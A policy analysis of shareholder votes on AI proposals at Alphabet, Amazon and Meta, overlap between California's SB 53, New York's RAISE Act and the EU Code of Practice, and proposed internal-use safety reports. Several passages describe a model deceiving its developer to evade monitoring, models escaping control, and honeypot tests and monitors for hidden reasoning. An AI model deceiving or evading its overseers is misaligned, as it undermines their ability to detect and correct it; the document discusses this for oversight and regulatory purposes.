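Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Some requests at other companies got much more support in 2024. At Apple, more than a third of the votes were for a request for a report on the company's use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. A similar request at Netflix got more than 40%. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, filed both.

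Those two requests may be weaker evidence for broad wording than they seem. They left the company to decide almost everything about the report, but they also came soon after the Hollywood strikes of 2023, in which writers and actors demanded limits on AI. Glass Lewis think the strikes are probably why media companies received so many AI proposals that year.

The table lists seven votes from 2026, starting with requests for reports and ending with demands for particular bodies. The last column estimates support among shareholders other than the founders.

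| What the proposal asked for | Company | Support | Support without founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assessment of the risks from unethical or improper use of outside data in AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26.1% |
| The same | Meta | 10.2% | 26.0% |
| A report on how AI and data centres affect the company's existing climate targets | Amazon | 18.4% | Not adjusted |
| A similar report | Alphabet | 7.4% | 15.7% |
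| A similar report | Meta | 6.9% | 17.6% |
| Formal responsibility for AI oversight for the board's audit committee | Alphabet | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| An advisory council on AI, focused on workers | Amazon | 0.001% (doubtful) | Not adjusted |

Average support fell by more than a fifth between 2025 and 2026, probably because less popular proposals joined the ballot rather than because investors turned against the same requests. Amazon's climate proposal had received 20.1% in 2025. The data proposal had received 12.4% at Alphabet and 9.9% at Meta that year, so its support barely changed at either company.

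The figure for Amazon's advisory council, one vote in 100,000, is hard to believe, because even the least popular kinds of proposal usually get one or two percent. It may be a misprint, or someone may have raised the proposal at the meeting without its appearing on Amazon's proxy card, in which case the company can often cast the votes it holds for absent shareholders against it. The official vote count that Amazon has to file with the SEC would be a more reliable source. If the 7.6% average covers ten proposals, leaving this one out raises it to 8.4%.

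### Taking out the founders' votes

Founders hold 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, because they own special shares that carry ten votes each. To estimate what everyone else thought, assume that the founders voted against a proposal and that all the other shareholders voted. The founders' share then comes out of the total. For the data proposal at Alphabet:

12.3% ÷ (100% − 52.9%) = 12.3 ÷ 47.1 = 26.1%

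Some outside shareholders normally don't vote, so their true support was probably a little higher. The method puts outside support for the proposals to abolish the special shares at 66% at Alphabet and 68% at Meta, which is consistent with Glass Lewis's report that a majority of outside shareholders voted in favour.

Excluding the founders' shares narrows the gap between the climate votes. In the raw figures, support at Amazon was more than twice that at Alphabet or Meta. After the adjustment, support is between 15.7% and 17.6% at Alphabet and Meta, and 18.4% at Amazon. Most of the raw gap therefore comes from the founders' shares rather than the wording of the requests.

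Founder control can also keep a request off later ballots. Shareholders have voted on the data proposal at least twice at both Alphabet and Meta, and it got less than 15% of the vote each time. Both companies may therefore exclude it in 2027, although about a quarter of outside shareholders supported it. The climate proposal at Amazon got at least 15%, so it can return once more, but it would then need 25% to stay eligible.

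### Does prescriptive wording lower support?

Large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard say in their voting guidelines that they count excessive prescription against a proposal and consider whether the request would add to what the company already discloses. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, written by Mishra for the voting adviser ISS, lists prescriptive proposals among the reasons for falling support on environmental and social subjects. Glass Lewis, the other big voting adviser, thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution.

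The best comparison in the AI votes is between proposals at Alphabet, because the company, the year and the founders are the same. The demand to put the audit committee in charge of AI got 3.7% support, half as much as the proposal for a climate report and less than a third as much as the one for a data assessment. But the proposals differ in subject as well as wording. Glass Lewis also suggests that investors may have thought audit committees were already overstretched, so an investor could have voted against the proposal while still wanting stronger oversight of AI.

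Votes on corporate governance are evidence against the idea that prescriptive wording alone explains low support for proposals. Mishra reports average support of 82.7% for making every director stand for election each year and 56.4% for scrapping rules that require more than a simple majority, though both requests name the exact change the company should make. Proposals to abolish special voting shares averaged 28.4%, while a much milder request, to publish the vote count for each class of share, got only 17.3%. If investors disliked prescription, the milder request should have done better. Mishra suggests that investors may feel they can calculate the counts themselves, or may not have decided how to vote on a new subject.

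Investors seem willing to prescribe a remedy that they already know and agree on. They have debated annual elections for decades, but they have no settled view on which committee should oversee AI or whether a council of workers would help. This would explain the results at Alphabet even if investors don't dislike detailed requests in general.

Part of the decline may also have nothing to do with AI. Average support for all environmental and social proposals fell from 15.5% in 2024 to 10.6% in 2025 and 9.7% in 2026. These averages include proposals that attack diversity and climate policies, which got about 1.6%. Without them, average support rose from 14.3% in 2025 to 15.2% in 2026, and support for climate proposals rose from 12.1% to 18.2%. The general fall in support may therefore have contributed to the sharp fall in support for AI proposals between 2024 and 2025, but it explains the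 2026 fall less well.

Companies now disclose more, too. When Apple's shareholders voted in February 2024, the company had not yet announced its main AI features, and they would have learned a lot from a general report. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have since published safety frameworks, so an investor who reads a similar request today may think the company has answered it. Mishra gives better disclosure by large companies as one reason for lower support. Investors may be wrong to be satisfied, since a framework contains promises and no test results.

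A sponsor's identity seems to matter less than one might expect. The data proposal had the highest outside support of any AI proposal at the three companies, although it was filed by a conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center, and many conservative proposals get almost no votes. It raised legal and financial risks that investors of any politics might worry about, and it let the company decide how to assess them.

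The votes also leave out many of the most prescriptive requests, because companies exclude them from the ballot and some investors no longer file them. A fairer test would compare a broad and a detailed version of the same request. A company could drop one as a duplicate if it received both, so investors would have to file them at similar companies in the same year and adjust the results for founders' votes. With only a handful of listed developers, it would take several years to learn much. The existing votes are consistent with the idea that requests lose support when they prescribe an unfamiliar remedy, but they can't show how much.

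### Getting disclosure without a majority

An investor doesn't need to win a vote if the company agrees beforehand to publish the information. By the end of June 2026, according to Mishra, investors had withdrawn 54 of the 275 environmental and social proposals filed that season, or 20%. A year earlier they had withdrawn 132 of 482, or 27%. Fewer filings explain most of the drop in withdrawals, but not the lower rate. A company that expects a proposal to get 8% of the vote has little reason to bargain over it. Some bargaining may also have moved to private talks before filing, which leave no public record.

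One of the SEC's reasons for abolishing the rule is that investors can use this kind of bargaining, backed by the threat of a proposal, to win private benefits or advance interests that other shareholders don't share. For someone who wants safety information, though, negotiating has a practical advantage over a vote. The two sides can agree on a date, a format and a list of contents that would look like micromanagement in a public proposal, and the company can explain which details it can't publish.

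A withdrawal doesn't prove that disclosure improved, because the company may have offered only a meeting or a vague promise. Neither Mishra nor Glass Lewis compares what investors asked for with what companies then published, and neither names an AI proposal that led a company to publish the requested report. Shareholders filed the climate request at Amazon again after it won a fifth of the votes in 2025, so some evidently still thought the information was missing.

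Before crediting a proposal with a result, an observer should compare the request with the published document item by item. The information has to be new, and the timing has to fit. Even then, the company may have been responding to a law. If Alphabet publishes a report just before a legal deadline, for example, the report is weak evidence of shareholder influence.

### A request that investors could use

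Suppose that an investor in a listed developer drafts the following proposal, an invented example that makes most of the usual mistakes:

> By 1 March, the board shall form a committee of three independent AI scientists. The committee shall test every model each month on ten named benchmarks and may stop any release.

The word "shall" makes the proposal an order, which state law generally doesn't allow shareholders to give. The proposal also fixes the deadline, the membership, the method and the frequency of testing, and it gives outsiders a power that boards normally keep. An investor who agrees with five of these choices may vote against the proposal because of the sixth.

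A more usable version asks about the same concern, which is whether anyone can stop a dangerous release:

> Shareholders request that the board publish a report, at reasonable cost and without confidential information, on whether and how it oversees severe risks from the company's most capable AI models. The report should state who can delay a release, which test results and incidents reach the board, and what has changed in the past year.

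This version specifies the subject and a few fields but lets the company choose the committee and the tests. The wording "whether and how" worked at State Street. The request also covers standing arrangements, not what directors said to each other. In 2025, SEC staff let the retailer Tractor Supply exclude a request for the research and analysis behind its board's decision to change its diversity policy, but they refused to let Verizon exclude a question about how it oversees the risk of discriminating against advertisers. These decisions no longer bind anyone, if they ever did, but a court or a company's lawyers may still look to them for guidance.

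The investor drops the monthly tests and the veto to improve its chance of getting an answer. The company could still reply with boilerplate, such as a sentence saying that the audit committee regularly reviews AI risks. The named fields make such a reply easier to challenge, because a reader can see at once that the company hasn't said who can delay a release. The investor can raise the omission at its next meeting with the company, and can ask privately for the testing details it left out of the proposal.

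## Removing duplicate requests across laws and codes

From January 2027, a large frontier developer that sells its models in both the United States and Europe will have to report under California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have agreed to meet the AI Act's requirements by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Much of what the three laws require overlaps, so they are an obvious place to look for duplicate requests. But a request is a duplicate only if an answer the developer has already given elsewhere would satisfy it, and many of these requests differ in their threshold, definitions, reader or deadline.

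### What the three regimes require

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, and she signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that she had made the amendments a condition of her first signature, and that most of them bring the act into line with SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her as saying that the first version would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", which suggests that vague requirements can burden companies as well as detailed ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027,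 according to the official text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* notes that the EU's Code is voluntary. The AI Act behind it is binding, however, and enforcement began in August 2026, as it did for the training-data summaries.

METR (2026) compares the regimes in a summary last updated in July, and Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* goes through the two state laws clause by clause. The table combines their findings.

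| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York | Signatories with models above 10²⁵ operations, but the AI Office can exempt or add models |
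| Safety framework | Published; reviewed at least once a year | The same | Sent to the AI Office; summary published if necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| Report on a new model | Published by the day of release | The same | Sent to the AI Office before release; summary published if necessary |
| Risks from internal use | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Confidential summary to the Department of Financial Services, on the same schedule | Part of the model report |
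| Incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Company details | Website and a way to contact the company | The same, and a statement of owners and contacts every two years | Responsibilities for managing risk |

METR and Gluck disagree about two details. METR describes New York's frameworks as more detailed than California's. Gluck, who wrote before the final signature, found that both states list the same topics, except that California requires developers to explain how they "approach" each topic and New York requires them to explain how they "handle" it. A company that writes one framework for both states can avoid the problem by giving the fuller account. METR and Gluck also disagree about whether every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model or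 only the large ones. The answer makes no difference to OpenAI, but it could matter to a start-up that trains a single very large model.

Both states can enforce the commitments in a developer's framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. New York's limit is the same for a first violation but rises to $3 million for later ones. A company that makes the same promise in both states could be fined twice for breaking it, so its lawyers have reason to review shared text for each state even if its engineers don't have to rewrite it.

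### Requests that only look alike

The two state laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least $1 billion in damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human involvement, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. These requests are duplicates because a developer can write one assessment for both states.

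The Code's list of risks is similar enough to the states' definitions to cause mistakes. Both cover weapons and loss of control, but the Code's category of cyber offence includes attacks by people using a model as well as attacks the model carries out by itself. A model that makes human hackers much faster could be a serious risk under the Code but fall outside the states' definitions. A developer that copied its California answer into its EU report might leave out this more familiar danger. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which neither state's definition mentions.

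Incident reports differ even more. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt. A signatory of the Code has five days to report the theft to the AI Office as a serious cybersecurity breach. In California and New York, unauthorised access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

Now suppose that nothing is stolen, but a model deceives its developer to get around a monitoring system. Both states count this as a critical safety incident if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, point out that behaviour in a test designed to provoke deception doesn't count. The Code's deadlines are tied to harms and security breaches, so it is less clear whether a deception that caused neither would qualify. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds that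 the Act's definition of a serious incident was drafted for AI systems and fits models badly. LawAI argues for reading the definition according to its purpose, because a literal reading could defeat the point of reporting. Until the AI Office or a court settles the matter, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a developer must report such a deception.

If the thief's copy of the model contributes to someone's death, the developer must report to all three authorities. New York's deadline comes first, at 72 hours, and a reasonable belief that an incident has happened is enough to start the clock. The EU allows five days for the security breach and ten for the death, and California allows 15. California's form requires little more than the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer could send a notice written for New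 York to all three authorities by the first deadline.

But the EU also requires an interim report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports must explain the root cause and the chain of events, which nobody is likely to know after three days. So developers can use the same first notice across laws, but they need a separate process for the later reports.

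### A crosswalk for one release

A crosswalk makes it possible to count duplicate requests. Suppose that in February 2027 a developer with more than $500 million in revenue releases a model in California, New York and the EU. The developer has signed the Code and used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model. The table shows which regimes require each of 12 items of information that a reader might want. It leaves out incidents, because a release doesn't normally involve one.

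| Information | California | New York | EU | Could one text serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the company decides when a risk is too high | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What outside evaluators did | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release date, languages and types of output | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test results on weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the states; the EU needs more detail |
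| Test results on cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the states; the EU's category is wider |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the states; the EU can receive details that are unsafe to publish |
| Risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the states; the EU's version follows a different timetable |
| Model architecture | No | No | Yes | Requested once |
| Risk of harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | Requested once |
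| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | No | No | Yes | Requested once |
| Owners and named contacts | No | Yes | No | Requested once |

The 12 items lead to 27 requests: eight from California, nine from New York and ten from the EU. A company that answered each request separately would write 27 texts. Eight texts can each serve both states, which reduces the total to 19. Three of the state texts would also satisfy the EU, which reduces it to 16.

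Removing the duplicates therefore cuts the number of texts by about 40%, but eight of the 11 texts removed are duplicates because the two states' rules match. New York's lawmakers had made those eight cuts possible by March 2026, before any developer had to file there. Harmonising the EU's requirements further with the states' would achieve less, because most of the remaining pairs require different things.

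A company can save a little more work by writing the EU version first. Both states let it redact its public documents to remove trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity or national security. It must describe what it has removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. If a redacted copy counts as the same text, the answers on weapons tests and model weights can also be merged, and the total falls to 14. The cyber results would still need a separate label for attacks without human involvement, and the internal-use report would still have its own dates.

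These totals depend on the choice of items. Splitting "test results on weapons" into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear would produce more partial duplicates. The count also treats a list of languages and a full account of biological testing as one text each, so it doesn't measure how much time the company would save. The crosswalk is more useful for finding why two answers differ, because each reason needs a different legal remedy.

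### Legal tools for removing duplicates

Shared definitions are the simplest remedy, and they account for most of the savings in the example. But the definitions stay shared only as long as neither text changes. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. In New York, the Department of Financial Services can make its own rules. If one state raises its computing threshold and the other doesn't, a company could be subject to one law and not the other. A lawmaker who copies a definition should decide what happens when the original changes.

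A cross-reference lets a developer meet one requirement by pointing to a document written for another purpose. Both state laws let a developer include the required report in a larger document, such as a system card it would publish anyway. This works well if the required parts are easy to find, but if they are scattered over 200 pages, the developer saves time and the regulator has to search for them. A short index with page numbers would prevent this with little effort.

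An equivalence clause may let a developer file the same information once instead of twice. SB 53 has such a clause for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it intends to follow the designated federal standard then complies with California's incident rules by meeting that standard, even if the standard doesn't require it to report to California. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it also breaks California's law.

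The federal standard must be at least equivalent, so developers can't choose a weaker rule, and they still face the penalty if they ignore that standard. But the clause covers only incidents, so a developer would still have to publish its framework and model reports and send California its summaries on internal use. The clause also depends on a suitable federal standard. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by the end of November 2026, although a guidance document could also qualify.

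A single filing point would help when developers must send the same information to several authorities. Developers now have to deal with the Office of Emergency Services in California, the Department of Financial Services in New York and the AI Office in Brussels. Both state laws already allow officials to pass incident reports to other parts of government. A joint form could collect the common facts once, show each authority's extra questions and send the answers to the right places. It would be most valuable in the first three days after an incident, when the people who can fill in the form are also trying to contain the damage. However, one database would hold many sensitive details, so a single break-in could expose them all.

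The Code also reduces repeated work across a developer's models. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed, the developer doesn't have to hire an independent evaluator for it and may qualify for lighter reporting. This could save more work than any agreement between California and the EU, because developers often release several versions of a model in a year. But it also tempts developers to describe a model as similar when its safety is uncertain. Regulators should ask for the comparison that supports the claim, including any test on which the new model did worse.

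The EU gives companies another incentive to use a common format. Kodama and Chen quote guidelines for developers that don't sign the Code, such as Meta. The Commission expects these companies to explain how their own measures comply with the Act, for instance by writing a "gap analysis", a kind of crosswalk that compares their measures with the Code. The guidelines also warn that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A company that avoids the Code to escape its paperwork could end up answering more questions, and would have less control over their timing.

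### A federal law could replace the states' rules

The most drastic way to remove duplicate requests would be for Congress to override, or preempt, the state laws. The Trump administration has pushed for this since late 2025. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. A developer that stopped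 reporting to California because of them would take a serious legal risk.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, is the bill closest to replacing the frontier laws. It applies above 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the state laws. Developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites Trahan's office as saying that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

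Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only the state laws that protect people less than it would. The revised bill would also extend incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text had not appeared by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

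A federal minimum of this kind, usually called a floor, would protect the stricter state rules but might remove few duplicates. If Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident, that deadline would replace California's 15 days but not New York's 72 hours. A developer would then report to the federal government and New York instead of California and New York. Many laws would also be hard to rank by strictness. New York's RAISE Act has a faster deadline than California's SB 53 but lacks some of its protections for whistleblowers.

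Congress could keep federal law as a minimum standard and still reduce duplicate filing. SB 53's equivalence clause would already let California accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is strict enough, and New York's Department of Financial Services could consider using its rulemaking power to do something similar. The federal law could also require the agency that receives the reports to forward them to the states. Developers would then file one report by the strictest deadline, and each state would keep the power to investigate.

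Lobbyists for a single national rule offer little evidence about safety reports in particular. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from a faster spread of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but these cover all kinds of subjects, and only three states have laws on frontier safety. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel in December 2026, the group's president, Matt Schruers, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the data needed to do so. Those requirements do conflict, but a frontier developer faces no comparable difficulty when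 it sends the same safety framework to two states.

Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, goes further in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), arguing that there is no evidence that AI companies can't comply with existing laws. He wrote this two weeks before SB 53 took effect, so he could not have known how it would work in practice. Companies may also comply and still write worse reports because of the workload. Neither side has compared the quality of developers' reports before and after another state added its requirements.

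More states may add their own requirements. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the same panel that he would reintroduce a bill to make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. If he copies California's definitions, developers will have another recipient but little new text to write, whereas drafting his own would leave them with another similar request that uses different definitions.

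### One report on internal use

Internal use is a good test for harmonisation because the laws specify so little about what a report should contain. California and New York require only a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Delaney and colleagues propose a standard report that would satisfy both states and the EU. They wrote it mainly for developers' safety teams and intend it to go beyond the legal minimum.

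Their report consists of two arguments. The first is that the model won't do serious harm on its own initiative, and the second is that an employee or contractor won't misuse, steal or sabotage it. For each, the developer considers means, motive and opportunity. Evidence about a model's means, for example, could include how well it does AI research and whether it can hide its reasoning. Evidence about motive includes "honeypot" tests, which give the model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. For opportunity, the developer describes the model's permissions and the share of known bad behaviour that monitoring systems catch.

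Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable. They therefore want evidence on all three, so that the case still holds if one part fails. The developer also has to give the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion and, if it leaves out any kind of evidence on the list, explain why.

If a developer judges that a system is riskier than anything it has released, for instance because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards, and that the change undermines its last safety argument, it sends an update within 14 days. Otherwise, it reports three months after its previous report. A quarterly report can mostly confirm the earlier one when little has changed, and the developer can refer to recent expensive tests instead of repeating them. These rules should prevent much of the copying that a fixed schedule would encourage.

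Charnock and colleagues wrote a list of disclosures with the same three regimes in mind. The two proposals are still quite different.

| | Delaney and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those riskier than any the developer has released | Those that do sensitive work inside the company, even if they are also on sale |
| Contents | 54 kinds of evidence, if each bullet point counts as one | 15 questions, four of them priorities |
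| Form | An argument that internal use is safe enough | Answers on capabilities, use, safeguards and governance |
| Timing | Within 14 days if the earlier argument fails; otherwise every three months | After a significant change or every 90 days, whichever is sooner |
| Insider threats | A confidential annex on vetting, monitoring and access | Questions on access and staff rules, with sensitive details kept private |

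In a rough comparison, eight of the 15 questions in the shorter list have a close counterpart in the longer one. Both lists cover scores on AI research tests, the tasks given to models, human review of the code they write, safeguards, stress tests, signs of misalignment, differences from public models and the number of people with access. Another four questions match in part. The other three, which have no close counterpart, cover how internal models are related to released ones, which uses the company forbids and how it revises its practices.

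The difference in scope could matter more than the missing questions. Suppose a company uses its best released model, with the usual safeguards, to generate training data for its successor. Charnock and colleagues would include this use because the work is sensitive, while Delaney and colleagues would exclude the system because it is no riskier than the version on sale. Charnock and colleagues would also want the company to report a new sensitive use even if it thinks its old safety argument still covers that use. A regulator that adopted both lists without choosing a definition would create two more requests that look alike but differ in scope.

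Charnock and colleagues' four priorities would make a reasonable minimum. They cover what concerning behaviour the company monitors for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A developer could report on these every quarter and add the fuller argument that Delaney and colleagues propose when it starts using a substantially riskier model. The states' duties would then be easy to meet, and readers would get the most detail when the risk had changed most.

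The longer standard replaces up to three reports with one, but that report is much longer than anything the state laws require. Whether this reduces a developer's work depends on how much reporting the developer already does. Delaney and colleagues took many of their items from Anthropic's published reports, so Anthropic could probably adopt the standard with less effort than a company that has never written such a report. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to be setting up a list of internal models and a reporting process, but they don't estimate how many hours it would take.

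It is also uncertain how far the EU's rules apply to internal use. The Code requires developers to describe how a model has been used, including in building other models, and to protect against insiders. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Delaney and colleagues admit that the EU's position is less clear than the states'. If a company never intends to sell a model, a single report under the standard may therefore meet both states' legal requirements but be voluntary in the EU.

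### Do developers already reuse their documents?

The clearest case is still OpenAI's governance framework, which serves both California and the EU. The framework includes a paragraph on harmful manipulation, probably because the EU's list of risks is wider, and Californian readers get that paragraph too. Reuse can therefore save work, and it can also give readers under one regime information that only the other requires, provided the company doesn't cut the shared text down to what both require.

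OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office a full framework but gives California only what the public can see, so its case doesn't show that one document can serve every purpose. OpenAI's EU model report and its Californian transparency report may contain the same paragraphs, but outsiders can't compare them because the full EU report is confidential. The AI Office could publish how much text the two reports have in common without revealing any of that text.

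Developers can also start from a common template. METR (2025) released a safety framework, based on the Code, that any company may copy without asking permission. It has sections on mitigations, outside assessors, updates to model reports and the rule for similarly safe models. Using it could save a small developer weeks of drafting. A regulator would then have to expect identical paragraphs from several companies and couldn't treat them as a sign of carelessness. The regulator could concentrate on what the template can't supply, such as test results and the names of the people responsible.

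Charnock and colleagues suggest a different kind of reuse, in which developers turn their confidential quarterly summaries into public reports by removing sensitive details. This would take little extra work, but staff who know they will later have to publish the text may leave doubts out of the confidential version. The developer would do better to write the private report first and have someone else prepare the public one.

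### Reasons to keep some differences

Some duplicate requests are useful because different regimes catch different failures. The EU requires developers to report a stolen model even if it has hurt nobody, while California and New York do not. Both states clearly require reports when a model deceives its developer, but the EU may not. If the three had agreed on a short common list in 2025, they might have left off either kind of event. Illinois's law adds yearly outside audits from 2028, which nobody could have tried under a uniform rule that forbade them.

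A common standard could include every category, as supporters of harmonisation can point out, but companies would oppose such a long list, and lawmakers often have to give something up to reach agreement. This bargaining is why some fear that a single standard will settle at the lowest level. Fiefia made a related objection to a proposal to block state rules for three years, telling the December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". A weak national rule would be especially harmful if states couldn't correct it during those three years.

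New York's amendments show that alignment doesn't always weaken a law. Lawmakers broadened the definition of risk by dropping an earlier requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and they kept the 72-hour deadline instead of adopting California's 15 days. Colorado, by contrast, shows how quickly a state can retreat under pressure. In May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued, it replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on notices. Butler's group said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. However, Colorado was responding to lawsuits rather than harmonising its rules, and its law wasn't about frontier safety.

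A common standard can also lead developers to report only what it requires, and Charnock and colleagues worry that their list could have this effect. When regulators make separate requests, a company that has prepared a fuller answer for one regulator has less reason to withhold it from another. If they all use a single form, the company might never prepare that answer.

Confidentiality is the strongest reason not to merge everything into one document, since a company writing for the public has to leave out much of what a regulator needs. Delaney and colleagues would therefore put the details of staff vetting and access to model weights in a separate annex.

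A developer still should not have to describe its outside evaluators three times in slightly different words. The common facts can go into one document that uses the wider definition where two differ and labels the part that answers each law. Each regulator can then have an annex for the questions that only it asks and the details that only it should see. In the example above, the EU's annex would be by far the longest, and New York's would contain little more than the owners and contacts.

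## Merging competing standards: the record of sustainability reporting

Companies have answered voluntary questionnaires about their environmental and social effects for more than two decades. The questionnaires multiplied, companies complained about the overlap, and since 2017 the organisations that issue them have combined many of their requests. This is the longest record of competing voluntary standards merging, so it offers a rough test of whether companies report more once they no longer face duplicate requests.

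### What the four standards asked

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), CDP (originally the Carbon Disclosure Project) and the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) wanted related information for different purposes.

| Standard | What it asks about | Main readers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRI | The company's effects on the economy, the environment and people | Anyone the company affects | Still separate |
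| SASB | Issues likely to affect the company's finances, with different measures for each industry | Investors | Now part of a larger body, but still in use |
| CDP | Emissions, water, forests and other environmental subjects | Investors and corporate customers | Still separate, with climate questions that follow the common standard |
| TCFD | How climate change may affect the company and how the company manages that risk | Investors and lenders | Disbanded in 2023 |

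A steelmaker might have described its emissions as harm to the public for GRI, as an industry cost for SASB and as a threat to its strategy for the TCFD, and also reported them in an online form for CDP. The tonnage was the same each time, but the company had to write different text to accompany it.

### How they merged

The TCFD supplied the common core. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, had set up the task force, which in June 2017 published 11 recommended disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. CDP aligned its questionnaire with these disclosures in 2018.

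In November 2021 the IFRS Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees international accounting rules, launched the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The foundation took over SASB in 2022. In June 2023 the ISSB published two standards, one on sustainability in general (IFRS S1) and one on climate (IFRS S2). The climate standard includes all 11 TCFD disclosures, so the TCFD disbanded that October. In 2024 CDP began basing its climate questions on the climate standard.

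GRI remained independent. It published joint guidance on emissions with the IFRS Foundation in January 2024, and in May the two agreed to identify and align their common disclosures. The three standards that merged most fully all served investors. GRI's readers also want to know about harm that costs the company nothing, and a standard written for investors would probably have left out such harm.

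Companies still name several standards in their reports. ESG Guide's *Stats on use of IFRS sustainability frameworks* (2025) counts 2,660 companies that used SASB's standards in part of 2025, about three years after the takeover. Among large American companies that aligned their 2025 reports with the ISSB, 79% also used SASB and 73% also used GRI, according to Governance & Accountability Institute's *Making the Standards Work Together* (2026). The institute, a consultancy that helps companies write such reports, says these companies use one set of data for all the standards. The ISSB's standards also draw on SASB's, so a company that names both may not have done the work twice. Sustainability Online's *Canadian firms are consolidating sustainability reporting around fewer frameworks, says ISF* (2026) describes progress in Canada as slow.

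### Disclosure before and after the merger

Most of the growth in climate disclosure came before the ISSB had issued any standards. Among 1,400 sampled companies, the average number of TCFD disclosures tripled to 4.2 in the five years after 2017, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Corporate climate disclosures triple, led by banks, new TCFD report says* (2022). The share of companies making at least five of the 11 recommended disclosures rose from 18% in fiscal year 2020 to 58% in 2022 (TCFD, 2023).

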